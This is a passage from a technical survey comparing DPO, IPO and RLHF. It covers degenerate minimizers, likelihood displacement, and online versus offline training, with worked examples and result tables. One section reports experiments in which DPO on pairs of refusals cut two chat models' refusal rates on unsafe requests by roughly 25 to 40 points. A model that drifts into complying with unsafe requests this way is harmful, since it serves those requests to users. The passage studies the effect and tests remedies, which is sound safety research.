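Two-stage RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the reward model's loss also has its minimum at an infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimizer, even if the preferences don't follow that model. They argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the gap finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

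One test of the argument used three responses and a uniform reference policy. The data compared each pair once: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave A all the probability at every β tested. IPO, which fits a finite target for each pair, stayed near the reference when β was large.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, any β | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
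| IPO, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

A second test was meant to show that DPO gives zero probability to a response, C, that never wins. The dataset as printed contains only a win for A over B and a win for B over A. Training on these would not move a policy that starts at the reference, so the description probably omits a comparison that C lost. The claim is still correct, because if C has lost every comparison, lowering its probability always reduces the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this case to be much more common in real data than a response that beats all others, because most responses appear only once or twice.

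### Minimizers that abandon the preferred response

With incomplete comparisons, the loss can also be low when the preferred response is very unlikely. For example, if the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, β = 0.1, and the only comparison is one that A won against B, the DPO loss is log(1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β).

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.693 |
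| Moderate shift toward A | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.641 |
| Nearly always A | 0.99 | 10^−20 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Nearly always C | 0.01 | 10^−20 | 0.99 | 0.016 |

The last policy produces the preferred response 1% of the time and a response nobody judged 99% of the time. Its loss is far lower than the moderate policy's. Lowering B's probability to 10^−22 would bring its loss to the same level as the third policy's.

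Xu and colleagues' earlier example had the same form but relied on a response with zero reference probability, whereas here the reference policy gives every response positive probability. Fisch and colleagues prove the general result for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimizes the DPO loss if and only if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response positive probability, however small. All the remaining probability can go to responses outside the data. A softmax policy can approach such a minimum but never reach it.

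Fisch and colleagues add that β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but can't stop it. For the loss in the example to fall to 0.016, A must be 10^18 times as probable as B when β = 0.1, but only 63 times as probable when β = 1. A larger β therefore keeps a briefly trained policy closer to the reference.

IPO removes the infinite ratio but leaves C undetermined. With β = 0.1, IPO's target for this comparison is a log-ratio gap of 5, so A should be about 148 times as probable as B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.01, 0.00007 and 0.99 meets that target. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) make this objection to both DPO and IPO in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, because the two losses control a ratio and not the distance from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues, in their work on sampling quality, state the general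 version for DPO, that one can take any minimizer, rescale its probabilities on the responses in the data, distribute the remaining probability in any way, and still have a minimizer.

Full coverage would rule this out, as it does in IPO's uniqueness theorem, but Jiang and colleagues point out that real datasets almost never have it. They propose adding a supervised loss on the reference policy's training data to keep probability on responses outside the comparisons.

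### Moving between the reference and the preferences

Hu and colleagues examine how the minimizer changes as β goes from very large to very small. When β is very large, the minimizer should be the reference policy. For very small β, they consider two targets. The weaker target is a policy that always gives the best response. The stronger is a policy whose probabilities match the labelers' choices, so that if 73% of labelers prefer B to A, then B makes up 73% of the policy's combined probability for the two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that policy is proportional to exp(r), so three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

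DPO meets the weaker criterion if pairs come from the reference policy and no preference is unanimous. IPO meets it even with unanimous preferences. Neither meets the stronger criterion. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss can meet it if the loss depends only on the difference between an increasing function of π/π_ref at the preferred response and the same function at the rejected one. In a test with three responses whose target probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO, IPO and a Jensen–Shannon version of DPO all converged to the top response when β was 0.00001.

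A method can fail the stronger criterion and still solve the RLHF problem, because the closed-form optimum also concentrates on the highest-reward responses as β approaches zero. Developers who want outputs that match the spread of human opinion have a reason to want the stronger criterion, but they would have to change the objective as well as the loss.

A second test concerns prompts on which the reference policy already matches human preferences. Hu and colleagues prove that any loss in this family that improves the policy on other prompts must make it worse on these. This is because, when π_ref is proportional to exp(r) and β = 1, the closed-form optimum is proportional to exp(2r). For example, probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 become 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The policy is worse only in being further from the labelers' distribution, and its average reward rises from 1.58 to 1.85.

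Their own loss, TYPO, meets the stronger criterion and keeps good policies unchanged:

log( 1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) ) + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference policy. The second is the divergence that the pessimistic methods penalize when the reference policy is their baseline, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference produces. With the single comparison above and λ = 1, the loss has a unique minimum, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.53, 0.13 and 0.33. C keeps its reference probability, as it did under those methods.

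### Why preferred responses can become less likely

Training may not reach a bad minimizer even when one exists. Suppose the policy has a separate score for each response and training starts from the uniform reference. Training on the comparison raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, while C's score doesn't change. A's probability approaches 1 and C's approaches zero, so training never gets close to the policy that gives C 99%.

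Language models share weights between responses, which changes the result. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the weights. A small step on the DPO loss moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, and the two log-probabilities change by approximately

c ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l ) for the preferred response

c ( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² ) for the rejected response

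where c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on how well the policy already ranks the pair. The first change minus the second is c‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the preferred response always gains relative to the other one. But its own probability falls if g_w·g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². This is likelihood displacement. It requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger, and in that case the rejected response becomes less likely too.

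*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes which responses gain the lost probability. A language model turns the prompt into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's "unembedding" vector. If both responses are single tokens, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding vector minus the rejected token's. Any other token whose unembedding vector points in that direction gains probability.

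For example, suppose that "Never", "No" and "Yes" lie at −2, −1 and 1 on a single axis from negative to positive answers. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding toward the positive end, which favors "Yes" most. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", and only the hidden embedding changes, the results are as follows.

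| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes | No divided by Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 63 |

The DPO loss falls throughout, because it depends only on the last column.

Fisch and colleagues find a similar effect in a model that ignores word order and gives each word one probability. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "answer", and training prefers "good answer" to "bad answer". Since "answer" appears in both, training only raises "good" and lowers "bad". The probability of "good answer" first rises from 11% to about 16%, then falls toward zero as "good good" takes up nearly all the probability. Their theorem shows that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls at every step, although the probability itself may rise at first.

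### Experiments on likelihood displacement

Earlier researchers blamed displacement on limited model capacity, many training examples, long responses, or supervised training before DPO. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes with a simple experiment. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, briefly trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt with two one-token responses. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

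| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Preferred token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as the lower-case form, so the fall was harmless. It was harmful when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial supervised training and with IPO instead of DPO, so a finite target for the gap doesn't prevent displacement.

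For longer responses, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. Add up the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response, and call the sums s_w and s_l. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

s_w·s_l − ‖s_w‖²

This has the same form as the gradient condition above, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and sets a number of coefficients to 1, so it needed an empirical test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. Groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the probability of the preferred responses, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose.

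Pal and colleagues, who proposed DPO-Positive, suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. But edit distance did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. CHES tends to be high when the rejected response is the longer one, because nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products. A version normalized by length avoids this problem.

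The most worrying experiment involved safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They labeled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. They then trained each model on these comparisons with DPO.

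| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models had been trained only to refuse. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the data resembled the choice between "No" and "Never". Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences are unlikely to have caused the drops.

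The experiment also connects displacement to the non-unique minimizers. A comparison between two refusals contains no information about compliance, so the loss doesn't rise when compliance becomes more likely. Training didn't change the uncompared response's score in the example with separate scores, but it did in these models because the responses share weights.

Three remedies worked:

- Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses prevented the drop in refusals. In terms of the gradient, it adds a multiple of ‖g_w‖² to the preferred response's change, which offsets the overlap if the multiple is large enough.
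- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.
- Training on human-labeled responses from a varied set of models raised the probability of preferred responses and avoided the loss of refusals.

Razin and colleagues credit filtering with preventing displacement. But low-scoring pairs mostly consist of one refusal and one compliant answer, and these are also the pairs that train a model to refuse. Part of the gain could therefore come from clearer training data. Developers could make the data clearer without computing any score, by excluding pairs whose responses differ only in ways irrelevant to the goal.

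### When a falling probability is harmless

The preferred response in a pair is only the better of the two, and other responses may be much better. By the closed form, the optimal policy makes a response less likely than the reference does whenever its reward is below β log Z(x). In the three-response example from the first section, B beats A in most comparisons, yet its optimal probability is 0.29, slightly below its reference probability of 0.30. With β = 0.1, B's probability falls below 0.0001 because C gets nearly all of it.

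If the reference policy generated the data, training must lower the average log-probability of the responses in the dataset, preferred and rejected taken together. This is because the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference.

Song and colleagues defend DPO with a similar argument. When a network extrapolates correctly to a better response that isn't in the data, both compared responses should become less likely, as A and B did in the earlier example with a single feature.

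Preferred responses also became less likely on average in the simulation with 16 features. This also happened under online reinforcement learning, so a drop in the probability of preferred responses does not by itself show that a direct loss has failed.

The benign reading depends on the network extrapolating correctly. In the safety experiment it did not, and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models. The log-probabilities of the training responses fall in both cases, so telling them apart requires sampling from the trained policy and judging its outputs.

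### Stopping early and the direction of the KL divergence

If the minimum of the loss does not depend on the reference policy, DPO's success in practice must depend partly on training never reaching that minimum. Hu and colleagues make this point about early stopping, weight decay and limited capacity, which all restrict the policies that training can reach. Under these restrictions DPO and RLHF can have different optima, as the previous section showed for limited networks. Hu and colleagues compare this difference to the one between the two directions of the KL divergence.

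By the identity in the first section, RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π⋆). This is large when the policy produces responses that are unlikely under π⋆, so a policy that cannot match π⋆ exactly does best by concentrating on some of the good responses. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO instead minimizes the forward divergence, KL(π⋆ ‖ π), which is large when the policy misses responses that π⋆ produces. A policy that cannot match π⋆ then does best by spreading out to cover all the good responses, even if it also produces bad ones.

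The previous section's example, with two good responses and a bad one halfway between them, fits this account. With β = 0.1, π⋆ gives each good response a probability of one half.

| Policy | KL(π ‖ π⋆) | KL(π⋆ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, chosen by DPO | 2.93 | 0.41 |
| One good response nearly always, chosen by RLHF | 0.69 | 9.3 |

Each method picks the policy that is better by its own divergence. The claim about DPO is only approximate in general, though. For each pair, DPO minimizes KL(p⋆ ‖ p_θ), which puts the true distribution first, but p⋆ and p_θ are distributions over a choice between two responses, not over everything the model might write. If labelers instead picked the best of many responses drawn from the reference policy, and β were 1, the corresponding loss would approach KL(π⋆ ‖ π) plus a constant.

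With pairwise comparisons, DPO's solution can differ from the policy that minimizes the forward divergence. In Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example with β = 1, the forward divergence is lowest at θ ≈ −0.68. DPO gives −0.43 with balanced comparisons and 0.40 with lopsided ones, while RLHF gives −1.00. DPO's solution depends on which pairs people compared, while the forward divergence does not.

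Hu and colleagues tested a different restriction by adding the same penalty, α times the sum of the squared probabilities, to both objectives in a problem with three responses. The two methods gave nearly identical policies at α = 0, and the policies differed more as α grew. This confirms that the equivalence is fragile, but it doesn't show that DPO's policy is worse, because adding the same penalty to two objectives with the same minimum but different curvature will generally move their minima to different places.

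Early stopping has a similar effect. On data with one label per pair, β no longer determines the minimum, so the policy's final distance from the reference also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

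## Controlled comparisons of direct losses with reinforcement learning

DPO and PPO-based RLHF differ in their use of the closed-form optimum, but also in where their training responses come from and how those responses are scored. PPO also has more settings to tune. Any of these differences can produce a gap in results, so we can learn about the formula from an experiment only if it holds most of the other factors constant.

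### Reward and KL divergence in a sentiment task

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task in which the true reward is known. GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) continued film reviews, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's score for positive tone. The same classifier labeled the training pairs.

When the reward is known, one can plot each policy's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy. At any divergence, the policy with the highest reward is the closed-form optimum for some β, so the plot shows how well each method optimizes their shared objective. Across 22 runs of DPO, PPO and simpler baselines, DPO had the best trade-off, with more reward than PPO at every divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the known reward, which was a classifier's score.

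That last result shows that errors in a learned reward model can't be the whole explanation, because PPO used the correct reward and still optimized it poorly. This fits Ziegler and colleagues' earlier finding that PPO stopped well short of the estimated optimum.

The test is less informative about whether DPO reaches the optimum, because the plot compares the methods with one another and not with the exact solution. The labels also broke the Bradley–Terry assumption. The text with the higher classifier score always won, so a review that scored 0.71 beat one that scored 0.70 as reliably as 0.99 beat 0.01. With such labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gaps grow, so DPO's good trade-off depended partly on β and on when training stopped.

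For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on human comparisons. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 54% of the time with a prompt that mentioned conciseness but 47% with a simpler prompt, so changing the prompt reversed the ranking. The two methods differed in their loss, the source of their responses and the source of their training signal.

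### The 2024 comparisons

A year later, however, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in all their tests, which covered dialogue and code generation. PPO worked best with large batches, normalized advantages and a reference policy that was slowly updated toward the policy being trained. PPO's weaker results in earlier comparisons may therefore have been partly due to tuning.

However, as with REBEL, the moving reference weakens the pull toward the original model over time. This complicates the comparison because this version of PPO does not maximize the fixed-reference objective behind DPO.

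Their best-known result concerns CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. With ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples per problem, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4%, while the earlier 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode solved 16.4%. This shows that PPO can work well at that scale, but AlphaCode was not trained with DPO, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between PPO and DPO.

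Xu and colleagues also examined DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one as preferred otherwise. DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's outputs and the responses in the dataset. This is evidence that poor coverage caused part of DPO's deficit.

Reward quality is another possible explanation. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024), using the Tülu 2 models, as evidence that RLHF can beat DPO when its reward model is good. Shi and colleagues interpret some of Xu and colleagues' results the same way, because PPO had a perfect reward signal in those experiments. PPO could get a correct score for any new response, while DPO had only its fixed pairs, so the two methods learned from different information.

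Shi and colleagues apply this account to the results of Rafailov and colleagues, and suggest that PPO lost because its reward model was weak. This may be true of the runs with a learned reward, but it can't explain why PPO also lost in the sentiment task when it was trained on the classifier's own scores.

Tang and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tang's group rejected several other explanations for the advantage of online training and concluded that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues found this explanation incomplete, because the reward model that labels the new samples was trained on the same comparisons as the offline policy, so sampling adds no information about what people prefer.

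### Are rewards simpler to learn than policies?

To find out why online training helps anyway, Swamy and colleagues used the same loss to train Pythia models offline and online to summarize Reddit posts. The offline version was ordinary DPO on human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one, and trained on these pairs with DPO. Both versions used the same hyperparameters and number of training steps.

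The online version's win rate, with GPT-4o as judge, was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's. The gap stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. The improvement was larger than that from a second pass of offline DPO. Both versions use the closed form in the same way, so the substitution cannot be the cause of the gap.

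They then tested several explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training controls the KL divergence poorly | Use the same DPO regularizer for both | Online training still wins |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts in online training | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Take all pairs from the supervised model, with GPT-4o labels | Online training still improves the offline DPO policy |
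| Reward models generalize better to new text | Compare reward models with implicit rewards | Reward models are better, but on familiar text too |

The first test is weaker evidence against a pure coverage explanation than it looks, because online training applied the regularizer to summaries that the policy produces. That is the advantage that Song and colleagues' coverage theorem predicts. HyPO provides better evidence because it adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO and still fell short of PPO.

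The third test had a second result that matters more for coverage. The original human comparisons involved summaries from many policies. When all the pairs came from the supervised model instead, the first round of online training, which started from that model, lost its advantage and only matched offline DPO. The source of the pairs may not be the only cause, because the labels also changed from human choices to those of GPT-4o, which was also the judge.

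Shi and colleagues interpret this tie as a sign that the policy class was too limited for fresh samples to help. That is hard to reconcile with the improvement from online training when it started from the offline DPO policy. Swamy and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the first round only relabels samples from the same model.

Their own hypothesis is that good rewards are often simpler than good policies. For example, it is easier to recognize a good summary than to write one. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, fitting a reward model first finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning only has to find the policy that is optimal for it. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that are optimal only for complicated rewards.

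This is compatible with their equivalence theorem, which assumes exact optimization. In practice, training may end at one of many good fits, and which of these are simple depends on whether the network represents a reward or a policy.

Two experiments support the premise. First, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Second, an ordinary reward model fitted held-out comparisons better than one constrained to be a sum of token log-probabilities, and adding DPO's reference policy to the constrained model made its fit even worse. The three models in the second experiment started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, so the differences in fit came from the form of the reward.

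Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage of online training would vanish in tasks where judging is no simpler than writing. They tried two:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, the policy has little to plan. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- **ROUGE-L as the reward.** This metric measures the overlap between a summary and a human-written reference summary. Scoring well requires knowledge of the reference, and anyone who has it can simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement at all.

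Both predictions came true, but the results have other possible explanations. Limiting summaries to two words greatly reduces the number of possible responses, which improves coverage as well as making planning easier. The ROUGE-L reward depends on a text that the reward model doesn't see, so the reward model's scores may be too inaccurate to help. A test that varied the difficulty of writing without changing coverage or reward accuracy would be more convincing.

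The hypothesis also does not easily explain the tie with pairs from the supervised model. The online version had a separate reward model in that case too, so its search should have been easier from the first round. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough comparisons, but their dataset was too small to show this.

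### Weakening the policy or the reward model

Unlike Swamy and colleagues, who changed the task, Shi and colleagues changed the networks. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from the SafeRLHF project and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They then trained on 10,000 prompts, in three rounds of two passes each, and repeated every experiment with three seeds.

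The comparison was between online DPO and REBEL's regression, which replaced PPO and used a fixed reference and pairs sampled from the current policy. The "RLHF" side therefore also uses the inverted formula, but it is still a fair stand-in for reinforcement learning because its expected gradient on such pairs is proportional to the policy gradient. It also avoids PPO's instability, which affected some of the earlier comparisons.

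Online DPO received the exact preference probabilities implied by the true reward instead of single labels. Both methods had fresh samples, and DPO had no label noise, which removes two common explanations for a gap between them.

| Policy | Reward model for RLHF | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | True reward | RLHF, clearly so when rewards are large |
| First half of the layers frozen | True reward | RLHF |
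| All layers trained | Learned, with only the last block and output layer trained | Online DPO |
| First half of the layers frozen | Learned, with only the last block and output layer trained | Online DPO |

In the first row, Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 or 4, and RLHF's advantage grew with the multiplier. This happens because DPO uses the logistic function. At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, DPO pushes the implicit rewards of a pair apart with a force proportional to σ(gap) − 1/2, where the gap is the difference between the pair's true rewards. Doubling the gap from 0.4 to 0.8 nearly doubles this force, but doubling it from 4 to 8 raises it by only 4%. The regression's force doubles in both cases. The two methods have the same optimum here, so the difference comes from how training reaches it.

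The second row is the best test of misspecification, because only the loss differs. The result agrees with Shi and colleagues' theorem that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is limited. But the gap may have another cause besides the frozen layers, because the first row shows that the loss can matter even for an unrestricted policy. Measuring the effect of misspecification requires comparing the gaps in the two rows at the same reward scale.

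The last two rows are less informative about DPO, because online DPO's labels came from the true reward while RLHF used an inferior copy of it. Training on the true reward unsurprisingly works better. In ordinary practice, DPO has no access to the true reward, and the reward model and the policy learn from the same human labels.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues used 1,000 to 9,000 existing comparisons to measure how well each method learns the reward. An ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer, for labels of both overall quality and safety. This agrees with their sample-efficiency theorem. However, they trained both with the same settings and did little tuning, and a learning rate that suits a reward model may not suit DPO.

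### Giving DPO fresh samples

The most direct way to separate coverage from the formula is to keep DPO's loss and change only how recent its samples are. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Their offline version sampled all responses from the initial model, the online version sampled from the current policy at every step, and a semi-online version updated the sampling model every few steps.

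They compared these with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It is based on PPO and doesn't substitute the closed-form optimum into its loss.

A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses to general instructions. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

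| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, sampler updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat GRPO on three of these tests and closed about three quarters of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO on the fourth, Arena-Hard. With an older GPT-4 model as judge, online DPO also led on Arena-Hard, by 60.1 to 55.0. In these experiments, nearly all of offline DPO's disadvantage disappeared once it had fresh samples, although its loss still relied on the inverted formula.

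The offline pairs also came from the reference policy, and the same reward source labeled them, so neither a mismatch with other models' responses nor a worse labeler can explain offline DPO's low scores. Offline DPO lacked data on the responses that become common as the policy changes. The samples did not have to come from the current policy at every step. On MATH-500, updating the sampling model only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, slightly more than updating it at every step.

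Equal benchmark scores don't mean that online DPO finds the closed-form optimum. Each training pair had a definite winner and loser, so the loss again had no finite target. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried updating the reference policy along with the sampling model. The derivation assumes a fixed reference, but on mathematics, keeping it fixed made response lengths collapse and rewards fall.

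Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in the mathematics runs, where the probability of the preferred responses did not fall much and adding a supervised loss on them did not help. But the policy's next-token distribution became much less varied in all the online mathematics runs, including GRPO's, even though they used fresh samples. Adding an entropy bonus did not reliably fix this.

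REBEL outperformed iterative DPO, which shows that fresh samples do not always make DPO as good as methods that use numerical rewards. Some of the remaining gap can come from using labels that discard the size of the reward differences, which the closed form does not require.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reduced a different confound by running many methods in one codebase. All the models were versions of Qwen 2.5. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, while offline DPO scored 49.1%. DPO also scored below ordinary supervised training on correct solutions, which reached 54.4%. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, 34.0% to 32.5%.

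The advantage also did not carry over to MATH, a harder test, where the five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li attributes much of the GSM8K difference to producing answers in the expected format. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so their objective differed from DPO's. Two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters. Scores therefore varied much more among the versions of reinforcement learning than between the best of them and DPO.

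In a wider test, Li compared 20 DPO variants, including one labeled online DPO, with the original and found none significantly better. However, the statistical threshold was so strict that a 4-point improvement from ORPO did not pass it, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from fresh samples.

Format also matters in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), which compares offline DPO with online GRPO in a system that turns requests into audio settings. With a small β, DPO often failed to produce valid output. GRPO was more stable because invalid samples immediately received a reward of −1. This is a clear case of fresh samples correcting responses that the dataset leaves out, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of sampling and the explicit format penalty, which the DPO loss lacks.

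The largest recent comparison has more mixed results. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on the developers' main benchmarks. The 8B runs started from a supervised checkpoint, and the 70B runs from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning. The two columns use different benchmark averages, so they are not comparable.

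| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 51.4 | 54.0 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| Online DPO with offline pairs mixed in | 55.5 | 55.6 |

Online DPO was slightly better for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one. Most of the difference at 70B came from chat, where offline DPO scored 39.5 and online DPO 24.2. Online DPO was well ahead on knowledge and instruction following. The starting checkpoint wrote short answers, averaging 253 tokens. Offline DPO raised the average to 501, while online DPO lowered it to 231. The offline pairs came from 24 other models, some of them much stronger, so the policy could learn from them to write answers it would rarely have sampled on its own.

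These runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of freshness. Offline DPO used a length-normalized loss with β = 25, online DPO used the standard loss with β = 0.1, and different judges scored the responses. In an earlier set of 8B runs, an implementation error made the supposedly online version keep sampling from the initial model, yet it still beat offline DPO by 0.7 points, compared with 0.6 in the later runs in the table. This is weak evidence because the starting checkpoints differed, but it gives no sign that freshness caused the lead.

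Online methods also use more computation than offline ones for the same number of training steps, because they must keep generating and scoring new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation. Semi-online training reduces the time spent waiting for responses, because the sampling model can generate many of them in parallel between updates. None of the comparisons in this section gave offline DPO a larger set of labeled responses to match the online methods' extra computation.

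## Measurements of the implicit reward in trained models

Researchers can compute the implicit reward of any text from a trained policy and its reference, and they have used this to check whether log-ratios behave like a reward function. Such checks cannot refute the formula, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states in a lemma. For example, a model that favors bad answers is optimal for a reward that favors them. How well the implicit reward agrees with people's preferences remains an open question.

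Researchers use three measures, and even the exact optimum for the labelers' reward would not do well on all of them.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for the closed-form optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | The policy's probabilities for the two responses in a labeled pair | Depends on the reference policy and β |
| Implicit reward accuracy | The log-ratios of the same two responses | As high as any method can reach |
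| Win rate | The policy's own responses and someone else's, according to a judge | Should generally rise as β falls |

In an earlier example, the reference probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, labelers preferred the second response, and the optimal probabilities were 0.77 and 0.23. This optimum is wrong by ranking accuracy, because the first response is still more probable, but right by implicit reward accuracy, because the log-ratio is higher for the second response (0.84) than for the first (−0.16).

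Wills and colleagues relate implicit reward accuracy to the DPO loss. If the loss is ε above the lowest any predictor could reach, the accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The best possible accuracy is below 100% when people disagree. If 73% of labelers prefer the better response in every pair, no method can predict more than 73% of individual choices.

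### Ranking accuracy and the reference policy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often π(y_w|x) is at least π(y_l|x). They used raw probabilities because people sample from the policy, not the log-ratio. Most of the chat models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

To find out what perfect training would achieve, they used the closed form. If a share α of labelers prefers y_w, then under the Bradley–Terry model

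π⋆(y_w|x) / π⋆(y_l|x) = [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] × ( α/(1−α) )^(1/β)

The right-hand side can be computed without training, using only the reference policy and several labels per pair. The table compares the accuracy of four public models with this ideal, using the median over a range of β. The normalized columns use the average log-probability per token.

| Model | Normalized: actual | Normalized: ideal | Raw: actual | Raw: ideal |
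|---|---|---|---|---|
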